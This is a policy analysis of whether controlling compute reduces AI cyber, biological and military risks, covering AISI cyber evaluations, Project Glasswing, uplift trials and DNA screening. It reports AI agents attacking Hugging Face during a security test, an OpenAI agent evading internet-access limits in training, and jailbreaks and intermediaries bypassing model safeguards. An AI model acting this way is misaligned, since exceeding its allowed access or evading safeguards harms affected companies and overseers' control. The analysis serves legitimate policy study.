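Measuring compute would not have exposed the Hugging Face attack. Even if each of the 1,200 agents had needed a few dozen chips, together they would have used only about 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. That is a large overestimate, because one copy of a model can serve many agents at once. An on-chip check would have confirmed that the chips were running a model in a security test, as OpenAI had assigned them to do, even while the agents were attacking another company.

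Officials would have needed the agents' logs and someone who understood them, or a prompt warning from OpenAI or Hugging Face. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about such incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Even under that deadline, OpenAI could have waited until July 22 to tell Congress, eleven days after the attack began.

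### Did jurisdiction help afterwards?

Jurisdiction was more useful once the attacks were public. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the FTC can now ask about the incident. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, or to a criminal who had downloaded an open-weight model, the FTC would have been much less likely to get answers.

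The government has this power mainly because the companies are American. The FTC could question OpenAI's executives just as well if the agents had run on chips in Abu Dhabi. Hosting would matter more if a foreign company had rented chips in the United States to run such agents, because the American government could then get the cloud company to shut the agents down.

The incidents also led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better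 safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The companies announced all of these as their own decisions, though fear of regulation, lawsuits or another embarrassing attack may have influenced them. A two-week pause was also easier to accept because they were seven months ahead of Chinese developers. If a company had refused to pause, the US government would have had no law designed to compel it.

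Congress could pass one, and the midterm elections in November made that somewhat more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and will control both chambers from January 2027. They will then be able to subpoena the companies that they can now only ask for information. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

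The FRONTIER Act is one of the main bills on frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors and more incident reports. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release.

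The attacks were only one reason for this interest. In September, senators from both parties were already working on a safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that they were largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. Coxon had seen a developer's work from the inside, and jurisdiction over data centres had not given legislators that kind of knowledge.

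None of these bills is law yet. Most need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. His administration may propose its own rules, since its new Super Intelligence Force is due to report in early 2027. The force's charter covers whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

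Any reporting law will also need officials who can assess what companies send them. The obvious candidate is the federal centre that evaluates AI models, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The government has renamed it twice, and WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether it can still do the job after recent changes in its leadership and staff (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

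## What has a lead bought defenders against cyberattack?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. The company kept it from the public and gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first. This is the closest so far to a real test of lead time, because outsiders measured the model's abilities and how quickly others caught up.

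### What Mythos Preview could do

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on the model. In the simpler kind, the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

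The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had done so.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems that had defeated the first version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

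These simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because the model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Who got access, and what they repaired

Anthropic restricted the model because it thought no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Keeping the weights secret would not have been enough, because attackers can also be customers. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of a hacking campaign, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

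Anthropic shares the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose first members maintain software that many other organisations depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the programme.

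Anthropic's favourite example is the Firefox browser. It wrote in May that Mozilla had fixed more security bugs in Firefox in the previous month than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times the 2025 monthly average. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 fixes in April 2026 and 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. That makes 240 to 360 fixes for 2025, so April's total did exceed the whole year's. It was also 14 to 21 times the typical monthly figure, so "almost 20 times" is plausible but near the top of the range.

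Mythos Preview found about 73 percent of the 423 bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 of these in Firefox 150 and roughly 37 in other versions. Outside researchers, other AI models and older methods found the rest. Mozilla had already reached 60 to 70 fixes a month in February and March, after it began using Claude Opus 4.6, a model that anyone could buy. It also credits the software it built around the models, which writes and runs a test for each suspected bug so that engineers don't waste time on false alarms.

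Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity. One such bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs web pages in a sealed-off process that an attacker must also escape. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs, but The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that no human team could have found so many this quickly.

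### How long did the lead last?

Anthropic's lead over other American developers lasted only weeks. AISI found that GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level of skill at cyberattacks before the end of April. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees this skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any good enough general model will also be skilled at cyberattacks, even if its developer didn't intend it.

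The lead over open-weight models matters more for defenders because any attacker can download these models. In July, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older American models. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, matched each Chinese model to the American model with the closest success rate, and counted the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

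GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on the short tasks, but on the simulated networks it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse on The Last Ones than an American model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when it was released. The estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model.

AISI had also found that, before Mythos Preview, the length of the short tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means open-weight models can complete tasks between a half and a third as long as leading models can.

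The July estimate may slightly overstate the gap, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models. AISI also compared them with American models from before Mythos Preview, and warned that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jump in April.

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The table combines their results on The Last Ones with AISI's earlier results.

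| Model | Weights published? | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | No | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April) | No | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Yes | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6, a model five months older, so it fits AISI's estimate of the lag. But K3 also completed the whole attack once, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who used it against ten networks like this one would have about a 65 percent chance of taking over at least one. Those ten attempts would cost about $460 at GLM-5.2's prices.

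K3 was much weaker at turning a known flaw into a working attack. On a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome, it scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76 percent for the leading American models. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they like, while the best models did so for about half the flaws.

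Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai has since published the weights. Its claim about the model's skill rests on its own tests, so it is weaker evidence than the governments' results for K3. The timing is consistent with AISI's estimate, though, since 4 to 7 months after 7 April is early August to early November.

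### Did a Chinese model match Mythos on Chinese chips?

*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that a Chinese model released in June 2026 may equal Mythos at cyberattack, and that its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. If both claims were true, chip controls could not have preserved even a short lead. The article does not name the model, which is almost certainly GLM-5.2.

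The first claim is wrong. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. The table shows how far GLM-5.2 was from Mythos Preview on a full attack. The impression that it equaled Mythos Preview probably comes from two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, which found it level with leading American models at spotting flaws and investigating incidents. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* concludes that these results support only a narrow claim about assisted security analysis.

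The second claim may be true. The Korean outlet Digital Today reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 without Nvidia chips. But similar reports about GLM-5 went beyond what Z.ai had confirmed, which was that the model could run on Huawei chips, not that it had been trained on them. Even if the GLM-5.2 report is correct, Z.ai may have relied on American compute indirectly, through distillation. Researchers at Graphistry suspect this, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

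### Which systems can people repair in time?

To repair a flaw, someone has to find it, check that it is real and tell the software's maintainer. The maintainer then writes a patch, and users install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but people still do most of the other steps.

Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security experts had checked 1,752 of these and judged 62 percent to be real and serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 2 percent of that estimated total.

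Some of this delay is normal. Maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder publishes the details, and much of that time remained. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, though maintainers may have patched the easy ones first. Finders then usually wait another 45 days so that users can update. Handling one flaw therefore takes two to three months, which fits within a lead of 4 to 7 months. The number of flaws is harder to handle. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

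Companies can repair their own code much faster than volunteer projects can. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and few volunteer projects have close to that many.

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. Mozilla normally keeps its bug reports private for months after a fix because some people update slowly. In March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, a program called WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch, and many British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Models like Mythos Preview shorten the time attackers need to exploit such a flaw.

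Hospitals are slow to update partly because a scanner or infusion pump may run on old software that only its manufacturer can safely change. Factories and power stations often keep control equipment for decades, and may have to halt production to update it. A six-month lead might cover one planned shutdown, or none. If nobody maintains the software, extra months help only if someone uses them to replace it.

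The owners of such systems can still make an attack harder by disconnecting old machines from the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping logs that reveal an intruder. These measures address the conditions that made AISI's simulations easy, where the attacker was already inside and nobody was watching. They also make it harder to exploit flaws that no one has found yet.

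### What did compute contribute, and what did restraint?

More chips probably helped American developers reach this level first. Chinese models lag about as far behind on cyber tasks as they do in general, so the cyber lag needs no separate explanation. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

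But the compute lead only let American companies decide what to do with the model. Publishing the weights in April would have ended the lead at once, and leaving the model unused would have repaired nothing. No American law required Anthropic to hold the model back or share it with defenders, and none stopped a competitor from publishing an equally good one. A larger national share of compute does not prevent such a release, and may make one more likely by allowing more companies to reach the frontier.

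Compute also matters after training. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further into the simulated network as it processed more text, up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes Drew Breunig, who concludes from this result that defenders must use more tokens to find flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. If he is right, a country with most of the world's chips should be able to use more tokens than its attackers.

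That comparison leaves out how cheap a single attack is. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so a small group can afford many attempts. But defenders do not always have to outspend attackers. A patch to a shared program protects everyone who installs it. After Mozilla redesigned part of Firefox to block a whole class of attack, AI models tried that route many times and failed, according to Mozilla's logs. Breunig's rule fits best when a company has set up its network in its own way, because nobody else's repairs will fix its mistakes.

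### The defenders left out

Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, but Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands will probably need access to the best cyber tools, and that the first group included few from power, water or healthcare (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details.

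Schneier is right that maintainers had patched very few of the reported flaws, and that outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's numbers. AISI's results do show that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at carrying out attacks, but they don't directly measure how well it finds flaws in real software. There is some evidence of that from Firefox, where Mozilla fixed 22 bugs it found with Opus 4.6 in one version and 271 with Mythos Preview in a later one, though it had also improved its own tools in between.

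Anthropic can reply that it chose organisations whose repairs protect many others. It estimates that a major attack on most of the June members could affect more than 100 million people. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle would have gained little from thousands of new users sending more.

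This reply works for shared software, but not for a hospital or water company that needs to find the mistakes in its own network. By August, UK AISI and CAISI knew of four publicly released American models that could complete The Last Ones, but only with their safeguards off. A hospital outside the programme could also download Kimi K3 to test its network, but anyone who wanted to attack the hospital could use the same model. The hospital's only head start was any patches from its suppliers that it had already installed.

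## Does control of compute reduce the risk of biological weapons?

Control of compute reduces the risk somewhat, mainly by keeping the best general models on servers where their developers can refuse dangerous requests. It does little about models that anyone can download, and even less about specialised biological models, which take far fewer chips to train. Defenders also need more time against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Mozilla fixed hundreds of bugs in a month. The US government took more than twenty years to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, and the requirement still covers only buyers with federal research funding.

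### States and small groups

A government that wants biological weapons can hire experts and build laboratories. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after it had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). Chip controls can't remove the expertise such a programme already has, and at most they slow whatever its scientists hope to do with AI.

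Small groups usually lack the experts needed to make biological weapons. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), people who work on biological risk often mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 13 people on Tokyo trains in 1995. The cult used sarin, a chemical weapon. It had also tried to make biological weapons but failed, although it had money and trained scientists. The fear is that a good AI model could supply the expertise that a similar group lacks today.

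Controls on AI would not affect an attacker who already has the skills and material for a biological attack. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at a US Army laboratory, so he already had both.

According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Deterrence works only if a government expects others to find out what it did, and proving how an epidemic started is hard. More compute might help investigators, but they would also need samples, witnesses and access to the site.

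### From intent to harm

An attacker has to get through several stages, and AI is more useful in some than in others.

| Stage | Could AI help? | Does the attacker need much compute? | What else could stop the attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes, by explaining published science | No | Police work, and AI companies that monitor their users |
| Design of a new or altered organism | Yes, especially specialised biological models | Some, but far less than a frontier model takes | Limits on sensitive data |
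| Getting materials, including DNA | A little | No | Checks on orders and customers |
| Laboratory work | Yes, with advice, but not with manual skill | No | Lack of skill, equipment or time |
| Release | A little | No | Early detection, treatment and vaccines |

An attempt at a biological attack fails if any stage fails, so a model that makes planning much easier may add little to the danger if most attackers would still fail in the laboratory. Researchers have therefore tried to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the tools they had before.

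### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). People who use the models also do better on written tasks than they used to. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the studies so far. In 2024, a randomised exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts both found no significant uplift. In a later Anthropic trial, people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. In a 2026 study, 57 novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI as without it.

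None of those participants had to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they made was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial tested what the models could do, not how well the safeguards worked. The people judging the results did not know which group each result came from.

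Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, and had sized the trial accordingly. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these success rates would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

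The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But the AI group also did better on other measures. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group, and they finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Even so, both groups said that YouTube was the most helpful resource.

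*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's paper on its own trial, concludes that AI probably had no large effect. That is a fair reading for models from mid-2025. The trial also shows that scores on written tasks can't stand in for laboratory results, because the novices' models included Claude Opus 4, which produced a 2.53-fold uplift in Anthropic's trial.

The trial is weaker evidence about a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. They also worked alone for four hours a day, while a determined group could share the work and take a year. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, each had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

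### Would newer models help more?

In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND published a second analysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a task that began with planning on a computer and ended with work by hand. Only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The rest did not, often because a model had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 (41 percent) succeeded.

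So both the models' mistakes and people's lack of practice probably held them back. The 41 percent figure may be too high for everyone else, since people who spotted bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift, but their study is not such a trial and does not establish how many more novices would have finished.

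Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people rely too much on laboratory work being difficult. In their own experience, the simplest kinds of misuse take only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half the novices, even in the group without AI, learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task the researchers had expected to be hard. But only about one in seventeen novices completed all three core tasks.

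The developers have also become less confident. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for helping a skilled user with dangerous research. It wrote of its current models that "we cannot make that same assurance", according to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. This is an admission of uncertainty, not a measurement of uplift, and it concerns skilled users, whom the trial did not test.

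Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks that today's chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on biological risk, but that models built specifically for biology could change this (summarised in Enikos' *New York Times*). His view is compatible with Anthropic's, because he describes the present risk and Anthropic describes what it can no longer rule out.

### Models on a company's own servers

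A developer that runs its own model for customers can refuse requests, ban customers and review what they asked. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which Anthropic did all three. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its more capable models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave only limited help.

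Another case shows how users get around such controls. Someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic traced the work to a military research institute. The request had come through an intermediary that hid its users' locations. When Claude refused a request, the intermediary's system passed it on to other companies' models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities.

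Anthropic also searched thirty days of activity by institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. State laboratories evidently find American models useful, so denying them access may hinder a state programme even though it has its own experts. All of these facts come from Anthropic, which gains if governments see foreign access to its models as a danger. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published them.

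Refusals can also hinder medical research. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious users, told The Irish Times that the same information can help make a weapon or a vaccine. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejects all dual-use biology questions. The large developers therefore run "trusted access" programmes that vet researchers before giving them the full model.

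None of this depended on where the chips were. Controlling compute reduces the risk only if the government makes every developer of a capable model refuse such requests too. Otherwise an intermediary can look for the company with the weakest filter.

### Models that anyone can download

A published model has only the safeguards built into it, and tests of Chinese open-weight models suggest that these are easy to bypass. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

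Newer models are better at refusing direct requests for dangerous help. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI put requests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and terrorism to DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request, but three ways of bypassing its safeguards worked 98 to 100 percent of the time and left the model almost as good at biology as before. A company could fix such a weakness in a hosted model the same day, but DeepSeek can fix it only in its next model because it can't change the copies of V4-Pro that people already have.

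These results concern whether a model will answer, and an answer is dangerous only if it contains information that helps. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag in general ability. The model was released in spring 2026, so it roughly matches the leading US models of August 2025, when Hong and his colleagues were finishing their trial. If the lag in biology is similar, V4-Pro may be about as useful to a novice as the models in that trial, which also had their filters off. If the lag holds, models that match the best of 2026 will be available to download during 2027, unless Chinese developers stop publishing their weights or run short of chips. Strict enforcement of chip controls might delay these models by about three months.

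### Biological models take far less compute

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the non-profit Arc Institute reported using two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs worked. These viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively small biological model with detailed data can produce such results, whereas general models improve mainly with huge amounts of compute.

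Evo 2's developers have published enough to estimate how much compute they used. The largest version has 40 billion weights and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each letter:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

A smaller version has 7 billion weights and was trained on 2.4 trillion letters, which works out to about 10²³ operations. The table compares these runs with the training run of a 2023 frontier model and with the limits governments have set.

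| Training run or limit | Operations |
|---|---|
| Evo 2, smaller version | 1 × 10²³ |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 750 H100s for 90 days, just under the American limit on remote access | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 1 × 10²⁶ |

A Chinese company could train a model the size of the largest Evo 2 in about three months without exceeding the limit in the November 2026 rule. Training the smaller version in the same time would take about 33 H100s, which a university department could rent. President Biden's reporting order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of the threshold for other models. This lower threshold would only just have covered the smaller Evo 2.

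Limits on data may reduce the risk of biological weapons more than limits on chips, because data is the input that matters most for a biological model. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be poor at designing them. This protection is imperfect because they also published the weights, which lets others train the model further.

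For now, biological AI models are mainly a concern when experts use them. Their designs still have to work in a laboratory, and a novice would probably need a general model's help just to use one. AI is also beginning to help with experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. People still had to keep the laboratory running. A state with good laboratories could benefit from such a system long before a small group could.

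### What could defenders do in a few months?

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what a customer orders and who the customer is. These checks work whether an attacker learned from an AI model or a textbook. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American rules back to 2002, when scientists showed that the risk was real by making poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies began to screen orders voluntarily a few years later. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the result "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He has a commercial reason as well as a public-interest reason to want a law requiring the checks, because companies that skip them can win orders from those that don't.

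On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified tool has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

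Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money can buy elsewhere. A terrorist group is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy protects against one only if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further objections from American scientists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out machines already in laboratories and doesn't cover every way of making a pathogen more dangerous. Endy calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work so quickly.

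The policy came 15 months after the President's deadline and takes full effect in October 2027. If an American developer released a model with a new and dangerous skill in biology today, a lead of the usual seven months would end before then.

A law covering all suppliers would take longer. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one bill, S. 3741, in January 2026, and the House has a similar one. The Commerce Department would write the rules, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in 2027 and give the department a year to write the rules, so they would become binding in 2028 at the earliest. Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it in June, as did leading DNA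 manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies would bear few of the law's costs, since it would regulate a different industry.

Screening in other countries matters too, because DNA is easy to ship. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That influence comes from the size of the American market for DNA, not from control of chips. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that they hope more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen orders and customers by 2030.

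Screening software can be repaired much more quickly. In 2025, researchers found that AI could redesign certain proteins so that the software no longer recognised them. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be harmful. The software's makers released fixes before the researchers published their findings. A lead of several months is long enough for such fixes, provided that developers tell the screening companies what their new models can do and suppliers install the updates.

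Detection is slower to improve because it depends on equipment and trained people in many places. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard way to identify it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Britain has started an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Vaccine researchers there should get early access to strong models, which is one benefit of good relations between the developers and a democratic government.

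Governments also can't use a lead in AI to make a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet, and making one after the pathogen appears takes months. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. Governments could use the lead to stockpile protective masks and reserve factory space, which would also help against natural epidemics, though building a new factory would take years.

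### Does it still help to have fewer capable models?

Supporters of compute controls can reply that delay has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. As a hypothetical example, if a model without safeguards raised the yearly chance of a serious biological attack by one percentage point, keeping it out of circulation for three more months would avoid a quarter of a percentage point of risk.

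They can also point to the intermediary that took requests Claude had refused and sent them to other models. It was useful to its customers because those models were willing to answer. If only a few companies had capable models, and all of them refused, the customers would have had to use weaker ones. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, likewise recommends delaying broad access to abilities that favour attackers, as one of several layers of defence.

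This reply is sound for the best general models, because few developers have the chips to train them. But the risk depends less on the number of models than on whether a good one is available without safeguards. If five developers would each publish an equally capable model and chip controls stop four of them, a small group can still download the fifth. The controls therefore reduce the risk most when they delay the first such release. After that, stopping another release achieves little unless the new model would be clearly better.

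Controlling compute hardly reduces the risk from biological models, because so many laboratories can train one. A state programme could train one even under strict chip controls, and one such model, Evo 2, is already available to anyone.

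## Does control of compute reduce the risks of automated warfare?

Control of compute can limit a rival army's use of large AI models for intelligence, planning and cyberattack. It barely affects drones, because they use small chips that are easy to buy.

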